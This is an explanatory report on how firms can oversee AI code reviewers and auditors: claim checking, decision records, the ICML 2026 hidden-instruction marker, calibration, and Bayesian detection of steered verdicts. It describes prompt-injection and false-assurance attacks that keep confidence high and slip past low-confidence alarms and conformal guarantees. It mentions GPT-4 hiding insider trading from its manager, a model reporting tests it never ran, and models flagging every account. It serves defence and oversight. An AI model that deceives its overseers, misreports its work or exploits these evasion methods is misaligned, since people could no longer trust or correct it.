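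Checking the claims separately worked better. One call to the model compared each claim with the code and marked it as confirmed, contradicted or unclear. A second call then ran the audit, with the contradicted claims listed as contradicted. In a final test on new functions, with the method and hypotheses fixed in advance, the check raised DeepSeek Flash's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The model found 23 vulnerable functions that it had missed without the check, and missed six that it had found without it (*p* = 0.002). Qwen-Plus improved from 78% to 84%, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.13).

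The 12-point gain is larger than the harm done by the false assurances, which had lowered DeepSeek Flash's detection in the same test by only about six points compared with true notes. A list of contradicted assurances may do more than cancel a false claim, because it also shows the model which check is missing. In earlier experiments, deleting the contradicted claims helped less than showing them, which fits this explanation.

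During checking, DeepSeek Flash wrongly rejected only 2% of true assurances but 45% of true warnings. These errors didn't reduce its accuracy in the final test when the notes were true, but a firm shouldn't discard a warning just because a model has rejected it. Checking also doubles the number of calls to the model.

Liu and Gao's false assurances were also easy to refute, because each was about code the model could see. A model can at best mark a claim such as "last year's auditors cleared this" as unclear, and someone has to look for confirmation outside the file, as with fabricated news. A firm should therefore treat an unclear claim as an open question and find out how the verdict would change if the claim were false.

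### What a useful record holds

Tracing a verdict and checking its claims both depend on knowing what the AI read. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* looked at whether AI trading agents keep records of this. It set five requirements for reconstructing a decision. Four of the studies it reviewed met three of them, and none met more.

| System | Inputs with times | Stated reasoning | Order linked to its purpose or authorization | Version and settings | Human approval or referral |
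|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, a live trading contest | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NextFund, a platform that tracks agents' portfolios | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| FinAbstain, which can decline to forecast | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Authority-Inference Separation, in which ordinary software authorizes trades | No | No | Yes | Policy version | Yes |

Only NextFund logged the whole path from evidence to trade. One person classified the studies, often from summaries, so some entries could be wrong. The classification covers only published research, and private firms may keep better records.

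The survey illustrates a complete record with an invented case. On Day 1, an agent reads a false headline that analysts have upgraded a company, and stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys shares on Days 3 and 5. A loss on Day 9 leads to an investigation. The record of the Day 5 order includes the headline, its source and arrival time, the stored belief, the model's version and settings, the approval, and the broker's confirmation. Each item is linked to the ones it depends on. An investigator can follow the links back to the headline, find that the news service never published it, and then follow the links forward to both purchases. An unrelated bond trade on Day 4 needs no further review.

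The record also includes the agent's stated reason for the purchase. This is the only item that depends on the agent's word, and it may be false. In one experiment the survey describes, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and usually hid the real reason from its manager.

For a code review, a similar record would hold:

- an exact copy of everything the AI read, including the author's description and the output of any tools, with the source and time of each item
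- the model's version, instructions and settings
- the verdict, with each claim behind it linked to the passage it relies on
- the result of checking each claim, and who or what checked it
- any human approval or override, with the reason

Recording the version and settings matters because a rerun may give a different answer. In one study in the survey, leading models repeated their decision on identical inputs in 50% to 96% of cases. If the investigator doesn't know which version produced the original verdict, they may not be able to tell whether a changed answer is due to an update or to chance.

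The cause of an error can be hard to find even with a detailed record. On a benchmark of failures by teams of AI agents, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Linking each claim to its source when the AI gives its verdict should make the cause easier to find than searching a log afterwards would, though the survey found no study that measured the benefit.

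The firm also has to keep the records long enough and prevent anyone from changing them unnoticed. US brokers must store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite, or keep a history that lets them recreate the original of any record that is altered or deleted. The EU's AI Act requires firms to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months. According to the survey, neither rule makes clear whether a model's instructions, retrieved texts and reasoning count as records.

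### What a signature on a record proves

A firm can protect its records with a *digital signature*, a code computed from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. If a contributor later edits a misleading description, the signed copy shows what the AI read.

A signed record can still contain false evidence. If an AI auditor relied on a forged delivery note, the signature proves only that this was the note in the file. It doesn't prove that the record is complete or that the note influenced the verdict. An intruder who controls the logging system can also sign false records with the firm's own key.

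A signature doesn't prove when someone made the record either, unless an independent party confirms the time. Liu and Gao's own study has this problem. Before testing the seven additional models, they wrote down their hypothesis and recorded a *hash* of the document, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. But they published both only after collecting the data, and no outsider had confirmed the date. Readers can check that the document matches the hash, but they have to take Liu and Gao's word that both existed before the results. Liu and Gao acknowledge this gap.

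The record is stronger if whoever supplied the evidence also signs it. A carrier could sign its delivery records, for example, so that a company couldn't alter them before giving them to its auditor. The carrier could still be wrong or dishonest, but the company would no longer control all the evidence.

### The marker phrases at ICML 2026

An overseer may also need to find out whether an AI was involved at all. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) checked this in 2026 for reviewers who had agreed not to use one. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission for any AI reading the paper to include two phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000.

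They found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. They deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI for more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because each paper's reciprocal reviewer (the person designated to review in connection with that submission) had broken the rule.

Reports of the case give two different numbers of reviewers. An earlier version of the post by Agarwal and colleagues linked the 497 rejected papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers. In the corrected version, 506 is the total number of reviewers caught. Of these, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for the rejected papers, and the other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. Some of the 398 must have been responsible for more than one paper, since 497 were rejected.

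A false alarm was very unlikely because the organisers had chosen the phrases at random. If an honest review happened to contain ten phrases from the list, the chance that they included both phrases for that paper would be about one in 300 million (10/170,000 × 9/169,999). Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review, among all those covered by the ban, at one in 10,000. A person also checked every flagged review in case the reviewer had only been pointing out the hidden instruction.

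The method is much weaker at finding everyone who broke the rule, so the 1% is a minimum. Most models obeyed the instruction more than 80% of the time in tests before the submission deadline, but a reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the AI's text. The trick was also publicly known for almost the entire review period. The organisers say it may have caught only the most careless cases, in which reviewers gave the PDF to an AI and copied its answer.

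The marker also doesn't show whether the verdict was right. The organisers stress that they did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer who reached an honest conclusion and used an AI to write it up would still have broken the rule. A separate objection to the penalty is that rejecting a paper also punishes any co-authors who had nothing to do with the review.

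The hidden instruction asked for neither praise nor criticism, so it was the kind of neutral trap that Lin had described.

An overseer who runs an AI reviewer can openly use a marker, such as a random code at the end of each file that the AI must repeat in its report. A missing code would suggest the model never received the end of the file, for example because an attacker had padded the beginning. A correct code would show the text had reached the model, though not that the model had examined it.

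## Calibration and what stated confidence can reveal

An AI reviewer can give a confidence figure with each verdict, such as "safe, 95%". Low figures help to find ordinary errors, but an overseer can't rely on them to pick out steered verdicts before tracing any evidence, because someone who can change a verdict can often change the confidence too.

### Measuring calibration

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. When a well-calibrated reviewer states 95% confidence, it is right about 95% of the time. The table shows ten invented verdicts at two levels of confidence.

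| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Squared errors | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.85 | 90% − 80% = 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² = 1.20 | 60% − 60% = 0 points |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring its direction and weighting each group by its size. Here it is 5 points, because half the verdicts have a gap of 10 and half have none. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence in each verdict and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if wrong. Here it is 0.205 (2.05 ÷ 10). Lower values are better on both measures.

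A reviewer can have a calibration error of zero and still give useless figures. If this one had stated 70% for all ten verdicts, its calibration error would be zero, since seven were right, but nobody could use the figures to decide which verdicts to recheck. Its Brier score would be slightly worse, at 0.21. The calibration error also depends on how the tester groups the verdicts, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a group cancel out. The Brier score needs no grouping, and a reviewer gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to being right. For these reasons, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure.

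### Three ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each and scored their stated confidence, with lower scores being better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. A human volunteer scored 0.105 despite getting only 70.5% of the answers right. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer must have had a good idea of which answers were doubtful.

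Other work is less encouraging. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models whose stated confidence stays near the top of the scale however well they perform. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the stated confidence of five of six leading models gave no useful sign of whether an answer was right. Average confidence differed a lot between models, so stated confidence mostly indicated which model had answered. Training may be partly responsible, since *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than models without that training.

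If a service provides the model's probabilities for the next piece of text, an overseer can also compare the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that uncertainty calculated from these probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does.

The third way to measure confidence is to repeat the review. If nine runs out of ten end in "safe", the confidence is 90%. This works with any model, but ten runs take ten times as much computation, and a reviewer that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. Steering can also produce this kind of agreement. For example, rewording abstracts made an AI's repeated ratings of the same paper more alike.

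There is little evidence on how well any of these figures work for code review. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) describes itself as the first study to compare models' confidence with the security of code, but it covers code the models wrote themselves. A firm would have to measure its own reviewer's calibration on past changes with known flaws.

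### Five steered verdicts in a calibrated record

Suppose the AI reviewer in the running example is perfectly calibrated on honest work and states 95% confidence in each of its 1,000 weekly verdicts. About 50 of them should be wrong. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about seven, so most weeks will have between 43 and 57 errors. Five steered verdicts would raise the expected number to about 55, which is still within that range.

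Waiting longer is of limited help. After eight weeks there would be about 40 extra errors, roughly twice the standard deviation of the error count for 8,000 verdicts. But to notice them, the firm would have to know which verdicts were wrong and that the honest error rate was exactly 5%. If the honest rate were really 4.5%, about 45 ordinary errors and five steered ones would make 50 every week, and the reviewer would look perfectly calibrated for as long as the steering continued.

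Calibration is also an average, and a person who wants to steer a verdict can choose a case where the reviewer is less reliable than usual. Suppose 950 of the changes are routine and the reviewer is wrong on 4% of them, while the other 50 affect payment code and it is wrong on 24%. The total is still 50 errors (38 plus 12), so "95%" is still correct overall. But it overstates the reviewer's reliability on payment code, an obvious target, where the reviewer is right only 76% of the time.

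### What attacks do to confidence

In an early study, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (July 2025), Obadinma and Zhu made small changes to questions, such as typos and synonyms, and searched for ones that lowered the model's stated confidence. They mostly used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. Successful changes lowered confidence by about 20 points on average, and many also changed the answer. For the larger GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, stated confidence fell by only four to seven points on average over all questions, but between 13% and 27% of their correct answers changed. Averaging several runs didn't prevent this, and most of the defences tested were ineffective or made things worse.

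Someone steering a verdict would normally want the model's stated confidence to stay high. Obadinma and Zhu also tested altered text that earlier researchers had designed to cause wrong answers, not to affect confidence. It made the models less accurate but lowered their stated confidence by at most 5%, so an overseer watching for a drop would have seen little change.

Newer models have the same problem. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four *decision models*, which choose from a few options and return a probability for each without writing out reasoning. The models answered questions about 1,440 artificial web pages, each with records that settled the question and a comment from an outsider. When the comment was harmless, the models were right 91.0% of the time and their calibration error averaged 2.6%. The calibration error rose to 36.7% when the comment stated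 a false conclusion and 36.1% when it misinterpreted the records. In 81.2% of the tasks, at least one of these two comments led the model to the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

The models were often sure of these wrong answers. In six of the eight combinations of model and comment type, most of the new errors had a confidence of at least 80%. Accepting only very confident answers didn't screen out the attacks, and sometimes raised the error rate among the accepted answers.

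A very short chain of reasoning helped much more. GPT-6 Luna and the decision model Luna Decisions share the same underlying model. On the manipulated versions of 48 of the tasks, Luna Decisions answered 39% correctly, while GPT-6 Luna, which was allowed to reason briefly, answered 96%. The average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds, which hardly matters in code review or auditing. In these tasks, however, the records on the page always contradicted the false comment. Reasoning may help less against a claim of earlier approval, which a reviewer can't check from the file.

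### Why a low-confidence alarm misses steered answers

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, tested an alarm that goes off when a model's confidence is low. Three general-purpose language models sorted news articles by topic, and some of the articles contained injected text that tried to change the answer. At least 92% of the time, the models' confidence was lower for a randomly chosen answer that the injected text had changed than for a randomly chosen normal one.

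When Yao and colleagues set an alarm for low-confidence answers to flag about 5% of normal answers, it missed between 36% and 73% of the answers changed by a simple injected text. The models were nearly certain about most normal articles, so to keep false alarms rare, the alarm could flag only unusually doubtful answers. In the first run, the cutoff was between 62% and 72% confidence, depending on the model, and one changed answer passed with 73%. The cutoff also depended on which normal articles were used to set it. For one model, the share of missed answers ranged from 24% to 64% across different sets of 100 articles.

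When the injected text was also designed to raise the model's confidence, the alarm missed 95% to 100% of the changed answers. Writing such text didn't require any access to the model. Rephrasing the question didn't help either, because the model gave the same wrong answer.

An alarm like this that missed half of the steered verdicts would flag two or three of the firm's five each week, along with about 50 honest ones. It would usually flag none of the five if the steering text were designed to raise confidence.

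Preventing the change worked better than looking for low confidence afterwards. Yao and colleagues gave the models rules to treat the article as material to classify and to ignore any instructions in it. When the rules were in the system message, the part of a request reserved for the developer's instructions, the confidence-raising text changed only 1% to 3% of answers. On one model, it changed 33% of answers when the same rules came after the question.

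Programs that look for injected text can be confidently wrong too. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), one such detector rated the attacks it missed as 98.9% likely to be harmless, on average. Recalibrating the detector made every score less extreme but moved none across the 50% line, so its verdicts didn't change and it still missed the same attacks.

### When a guarantee stops applying

*Conformal prediction* is a method that turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers, with a formal guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. For a guarantee of 90%, an overseer would:

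1. Collect cases with known answers and record the probability the model gives to the right answer in each.
2. Find the cutoff that at least 90% of those probabilities reach.
3. For each new case, keep every answer whose probability reaches the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 40%. If the model gives "unsafe" 55% and "safe" 45%, the method keeps both verdicts, and the firm sends the change to a person. If a false description shifts the probabilities to 25% for "unsafe" and 75% for "safe", only "safe" remains. The change then goes through without a human check, although the code has not changed.

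The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is, but it assumes that the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, which roughly means they could have come in any order from the same source. Someone who chooses a case or changes what surrounds it can break that assumption.

In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) set the cutoff for including an answer in a prediction set using four small open models that answered questions alone. These sets contained the right answer 90% of the time. That fell to 74% when the models saw a made-up conversation in which other AIs all gave the same wrong answer.

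When Hu and Su combined the four models into one system, the right answer was still in the set 76% of the time overall, but the figure for a group of low-confidence questions fell from 87% to 47%. Without knowing the right answers, an attacker could target the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident and reduce the figure for those questions from 92% to 52%, while the overall figure fell only from 90% to 86%. An overseer who monitored only the overall figure might attribute that small drop to a slightly harder batch of questions.

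An overseer can include manipulated cases when setting the cutoff. Qian and Xing (2025) found in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* that this can keep the share of prediction sets containing the right answer close to its target over a range of attack strengths. The overseer still has to anticipate the attack's strength, and a more cautious cutoff will send more honest cases to people.

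### Reviewers that flag nearly every account

An AI auditor that judges its own doubts poorly may reject everything it checks. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, May 2026) tested whether models could tell if a company's financial statements were consistent, using the annual reports of 43 large US companies. Panda changed a single number in some of the statements, usually by 0.5% to 20%. Fourteen models each judged 43 correct sets of statements and 62 with an error.

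| Model | Sets with an error flagged | Correct sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

The seven models in the last row flagged everything, so they were right 59% of the time only because 59% of the sets contained an error. If 1% of real accounts had such an error, flagging everything would be right 1% of the time. An overseer can spot this without knowing which accounts are correct. If earlier audits found problems in 5% of files and the AI flags 95%, most of its flags are probably wrong.

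The size of the error made surprisingly little difference. The next table compares two of the models with an ordinary program that checks 15 accounting relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity.

| Size of error | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 1% to 5% | 100% | 88% | 44% |
| 5% to 20% | 100% | 93% | 53% |
| Over 20% | 100% | 93% | 47% |

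The program finds every error that breaks one of the 15 relationships, whatever its size, and misses all others. Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was partly due to how Panda made the errors. Some of the altered figures had decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded them, the model found 79% of the errors, still without a false alarm. Because the test included only 43 correct sets, the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

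Most of the false alarms came from correct arithmetic on incomplete statements. The statements left out some lines that real reports contain, and Panda's instructions listed simple sums to check. In Cisco's accounts, GPT-4.1 added up the visible current assets, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with the stated total of $35.0 billion, but the missing lines accounted for the difference. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 were harmless discrepancies of this kind. Different instructions might produce far fewer false alarms, so the rates in the table apply to this test and not to the models in general.

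Panda calls this a calibration problem, although the test measured yes-or-no verdicts, not confidence figures. A firm should repeat its own tests after every update, because results can change between versions. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the correct sets, but the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all of them. Even a model that passes may miss coordinated changes, because Panda altered only one number at a time.

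### Setting a threshold for human review

Calibrated confidence is most useful for deciding which ordinary verdicts people should recheck. If *p* is the confidence in a verdict, *L* is the loss if it is wrong and *c* is the cost of a recheck, a recheck that would catch the error is worthwhile when:

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose a firm spends $250 each time a person rechecks a verdict. If a false "safe" on a help page would cost $1,000, the firm should recheck help page verdicts below 75% confidence. If a false "safe" on payment code would cost $50,000, it should recheck payment code verdicts below 99.5%. Someone who raised the confidence in a payment change from 95% to 99% would gain nothing, because a person would still recheck it.

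Raising the stated confidence to 99.9% would avoid the recheck, so the firm shouldn't accept more confidence than its own tests support. If it has checked 100 verdicts that were stated with 99.9% confidence and found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3.7% under the Wilson formula used earlier. At that rate, every payment change needs a recheck. Random rechecks should still include the most confident verdicts.

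Checkers should not see the AI's verdict or its confidence figure until they have reached their own verdict. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites research showing that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right ones that sound hesitant.

### Comparing one author with the baseline

With a calibrated record, the firm can also estimate how many errors to expect from each author or source. Suppose 25 contributors each submit 40 changes in a week, and the reviewer states 95% confidence in all 1,000 verdicts. About two verdicts per contributor should be wrong. Five steered verdicts would be hard to notice among the full 1,000, but if they all involve the same contributor, a careful recheck of that person's 40 changes would find about seven errors. An honest contributor would have seven or more only about once in 300 weeks.

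With 25 contributors, however, at least one honest person would reach seven errors in about 8% of weeks. The contributor's changes might also be harder than average, or use a programming language the reviewer handles badly. The firm can allow for this by comparing the contributor with others who do similar work and checking whether the pattern continues the following week.

A firm with too many verdicts to recheck can look for a change in the confidence scores alone. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor on programs that detect harmful text. The monitor compared each program's latest scores with a fixed baseline of earlier ones. At every score level, it compared the share of scores below that level in the two sets, and it took the largest gap as its measure of change. It detected 87% of the changes Leong introduced,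 after about 40 new cases on average. False alarms became 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic like that of a real service, unless Leong recalculated the baseline from similar traffic.

Those changes were drastic, because most of the text switched from harmless to harmful. Five steered verdicts in 1,000 could move the monitor's measure by half a percentage point at most. If all five were among one contributor's 40 verdicts, they could move that contributor's measure by up to 12.5 points, but chance alone produces a gap of about 21 points in one in 20 samples of that size. A reviewer could tell from the scores that a source's submissions had changed almost completely, but would have to recheck the work to find a few steered verdicts.

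## Deciding whether a verdict was steered and what to do next

A verdict can flip when the author's description is removed, or two models can disagree, even when nobody has done anything wrong. An overseer who sees such signs has to estimate how likely steering is, then decide what action that probability justifies.

### Combining two warning signs

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. In the running example, five of the firm's 1,000 weekly verdicts are steered, so before the firm checks anything, the probability that any one verdict was steered is 0.5%.

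Suppose there are two warning signs. The first is that a "safe" verdict flips when the AI reviews the code without the author's account, which happens with 80% of steered verdicts and 5% of honest ones. The second is that another company's model rejects the change, which happens with 57% of steered verdicts and 10% of honest ones. All four rates are illustrative, not measured.

| Verdicts | Steered | Honest | Probability of steering |
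|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| With the first sign | 4 | about 50 | 7% |
| With both signs | 2.3 | about 5 | 31% |

The first sign is 16 times as common among steered verdicts (80 ÷ 5), but honest verdicts outnumber steered ones by 199 to 1, so most of the flagged verdicts are still honest. The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds of steering = (1 ÷ 199) × (80 ÷ 5) × (57 ÷ 10) = 0.46

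Odds of 0.46 to 1 correspond to a probability of 31%. A missing sign also counts as evidence. If the first sign appears but the second model accepts the change, the last factor becomes 43 ÷ 90 and the probability falls to about 4%.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which no firm knows exactly. If one verdict in 1,000 is steered, a verdict with both signs would have only an 8% chance of having been steered. On payment code, where steering is more tempting, the base rate might be 4%. The chance would then be 40% with one sign and 79% with both. The firm should do the calculation with several plausible base rates and see whether its decision changes.

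### When both signs have the same cause

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent within each group. Among honest verdicts, for example, the second model must reject 10% of those with the first sign and 10% of those without it.

This often won't be true, because some honest changes are hard to understand without their descriptions. If the second model also reads the code alone, it may reject the same changes that made the first model's verdict flip. The next table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as this overlap grows, with the second sign's rate for steered verdicts kept at 57%.

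| Honest verdicts with the first sign that also have the second | Probability of steering with both signs |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 31% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 57% | 7% |

In the last row, the second sign adds no evidence. An overseer who assumed the two signs were independent would put the probability at 31% when it was 7%.

The firm can avoid the assumption by running both checks on past changes it knows to be honest and counting how often the two signs appear together. This takes many cases. If both signs appeared in five of 1,000 honest changes, the true rate could be from 0.2% to 1.2% by the Wilson formula used earlier, and the 31% from 16% to 52%.

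Signs, like second opinions, are more likely to be independent if they come from different kinds of evidence, such as a bank's reply and an AI's reading of the accounts.

### How strong an alarm has to be

The earlier rule for rechecking doubtful verdicts also works for suspected steering if it allows for problems that checkers miss. With a recheck cost of *c*, a loss of *L* and a chance *s* that the checker finds the problem, the firm should recheck when the probability of steering is above:

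*c* ÷ (*s* × *L*)

Suppose a recheck costs $250 and finds half of the steered verdicts. The losses below are the same invented figures used earlier for a false "safe" verdict.

| | Help page | Payment code |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a missed case | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Recheck above this probability | 50% | 1% |
| First sign absent (0.1%) | No recheck | No recheck |
| First sign only (7%) | No recheck | Recheck |
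| Both signs (31%) | No recheck | Recheck |

When only the first sign is present, spending $250 to recheck the payment change prevents an average loss of about $1,860. When both signs are present, rechecking the help page prevents an average loss of about $157, so it isn't worth the money on these figures. The table uses the same base rate for both changes, which probably understates the case for rechecking payment code. It also counts only losses from steering, and ordinary errors may be reason enough to recheck payment code.

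The figures also don't include the value of a discovery. Catching someone on a help page may expose that person's other changes. If the firm values this at $5,000, the help page threshold falls from 50% to about 8%, and seeing both signs together would justify a recheck.

Other responses need their own thresholds. Holding a change for an hour does little harm if the alarm is false, while removing a contributor can do a lot. At a probability of 31%, more than two-thirds of the people accused would be innocent of steering.

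### Telling a wrong verdict from a steered one

A recheck normally establishes only whether the verdict was wrong. Showing that someone steered it to a wrong conclusion requires three separate findings.

| Finding | Evidence that supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict was wrong | A test that triggers the flaw, or a bank's reply that contradicts the accounts | Whether the AI simply made a mistake |
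| Something other than the merits changed it | The verdict is usually "safe" with the suspicious text and usually "unsafe" without it, over repeated runs | Whether anyone meant to change it |
| Someone did this deliberately | An instruction hidden from human readers, a forged document, or records showing that the author knew a claim was false | Who was responsible, if several people handled the material |

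Suppose a contributor mistakenly believes that the security team has approved a change and says so in the description. If the claim leads the AI to miss a flaw, the description caused the wrong verdict, but the contributor made an honest mistake. The same claim would be strong evidence of steering if the security team had turned the contributor down the day before.

Repeated runs are less conclusive if the developer has updated the model since the original verdict.

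US auditing rules make a similar distinction. The PCAOB's *AS 2905* applies when an auditor learns, after signing a report, of facts that might have changed it. Its *AS 2901* applies when auditors realise they left out a necessary procedure but have no indication that the accounts are wrong. A new version of *AS 2901* takes effect on December 15, 2026, with an exception for cases where it is probable that nobody is relying on the report.

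An AI verdict can also be right but badly supported. If a hidden instruction produced a "safe" verdict on code that turns out to be sound, the firm should replace the verdict and deal with the author, but it has no reason to tell customers that the program is dangerous.

### Suspending the verdict and judging again

The firm should first stop relying on the verdict. It can hold a change that hasn't gone live, or restore the previous version of the program if the change is already live.

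Suspending a verdict doesn't require proof that it was steered. Journals can do something similar by publishing an *expression of concern*, which warns readers about a paper while editors investigate. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, recommends one when concerns are substantial and credible but editors don't yet know enough to decide on a correction or retraction. COPE also recommends one when the investigation will take several months. Sometimes the notice becomes permanent because the editors can't settle the matter.

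Under the audit rule, AS 2905, the auditor should first find out, as soon as practicable, whether the new information is reliable and whether the facts already existed at the date of the report. The second question matters for code too, because a "safe" verdict is wrong if the flaw was already there, but not if someone added it later.

The firm then needs a new judgment from a method that doesn't share the suspected weakness.

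| Suspected cause | A better way to repeat the judgment |
|---|---|
| A false description | A person judges the code without seeing the description |
| Doctored output from a tool | Someone runs a different tool on a separate machine |
| A forged delivery note | The auditor asks the customer or the carrier |
| A weakness in the model | A person, or ordinary software that tests for the flaw |

Asking the person who may have caused the problem has the same weakness as the original review. Under AS 2905, auditors should discuss the new information with the client and ask for its cooperation, which helps little if the client's managers wrote the false note. But the auditor can choose which level of management to approach and can go to the board of directors.

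### Rechecking related verdicts

One steered verdict is a reason to look for others. For research fraud, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says in *Scientific Misconduct* that editors can't assume a researcher's earlier work is valid if one of their papers is fraudulent. Editors may ask the researcher's institution to vouch for the earlier work, or they may retract it or publish a notice that its validity is uncertain.

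Bayes' rule supports this. Suppose the firm confirms that a contributor steered one verdict and now thinks 10% of that person's other verdicts may be steered too. Every payment change the contributor has made is then well above the 1% threshold for a recheck. A help page verdict with the first warning sign has a 64% probability of having been steered, which is also above the threshold.

The problem may not have started with the contributor. A false document could have come from a supplier whose records appear in other files. If the problem is a model that accepts claims of earlier approval, the firm should search its records for other "safe" verdicts that the same version gave on changes with such claims. This takes much less work than rechecking everything the version has reviewed. But if the model reported tests that it never ran, any of its verdicts could be affected, and the firm would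 have to start by rechecking the most important ones. COPE's flowchart for editors who notice a suspicious pattern likewise advises them to find out whether authors or reviewers are responsible, and whether a weakness in the journal's own system let it happen.

Some problems only become clear when someone looks at many cases together. COPE's *Addressing concerns about systematic manipulation of the publication process* (2023) covers paper mills, businesses that manipulate publishing for profit. It recommends judging linked papers as a batch and by the same standards. An author's explanation may sound reasonable for one paper but fail to explain why 30 others have the same oddity. Editors can act before finding every paper in the batch, and a pattern can destroy their trust even without direct proof of where the papers came from.

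That standard is enough for deciding whether to trust a paper, but it is too low for deciding who is guilty, because honest people can share a template, a translator or a careless supplier. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that mass retractions can include authors who had no part in the fraud. COPE now recommends that editors offer a new review of such papers before publishing the retractions. A firm could do the same for a contributor whose changes resemble the steered ones.

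### Telling the people who relied on it

A corrected verdict doesn't help anyone who is still relying on the old one. Under AS 2905, an auditor has to act if new facts would have changed the report and would matter to people who are relying on it or are likely to. The company should tell those people, usually by issuing revised accounts, and the auditor should make sure it does. If the company refuses, the auditor should notify each member of the board. Unless a lawyer advises otherwise, the auditor should then tell the regulator and everyone known to be relying on the accounts that they should no longer rely on the report.

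Notification can wait until the end of the investigation only if the investigation is quick. When determining the full effect will take a long time and a revision looks necessary, the PCAOB rule calls for immediate notice that people shouldn't rely on the accounts or the audit report. A firm that suspects a security flaw in its payment program has an even stronger reason to warn customers early, because they may be able to protect themselves.

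COPE wants editors to publish a retraction notice as soon as possible once they are convinced that a paper is unreliable, without waiting for a university's investigation or for uncooperative authors. Andrew Grey, a researcher at the University of Auckland who has identified many flawed papers, told Retraction Watch that this timing is too vague and that notices should appear within a few weeks of the decision. Notices can take many months.

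Both professions separate corrections from accusations. Under the audit rule, auditors should give precise facts and avoid commenting on anyone's conduct or motives. COPE says notices shouldn't suggest that a particular person is to blame unless an institution's investigation supports it. It also advises editors to give the general reason for a retraction but withhold details that would help others avoid detection. A firm could tell its customers which change was unsafe, what damage it could have done and which version fixes it, without publishing the trick or naming the contributor.

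### Replacing a judgment with a proof

An overseer can settle some questions without relying on an AI's judgment. One way is *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. This used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

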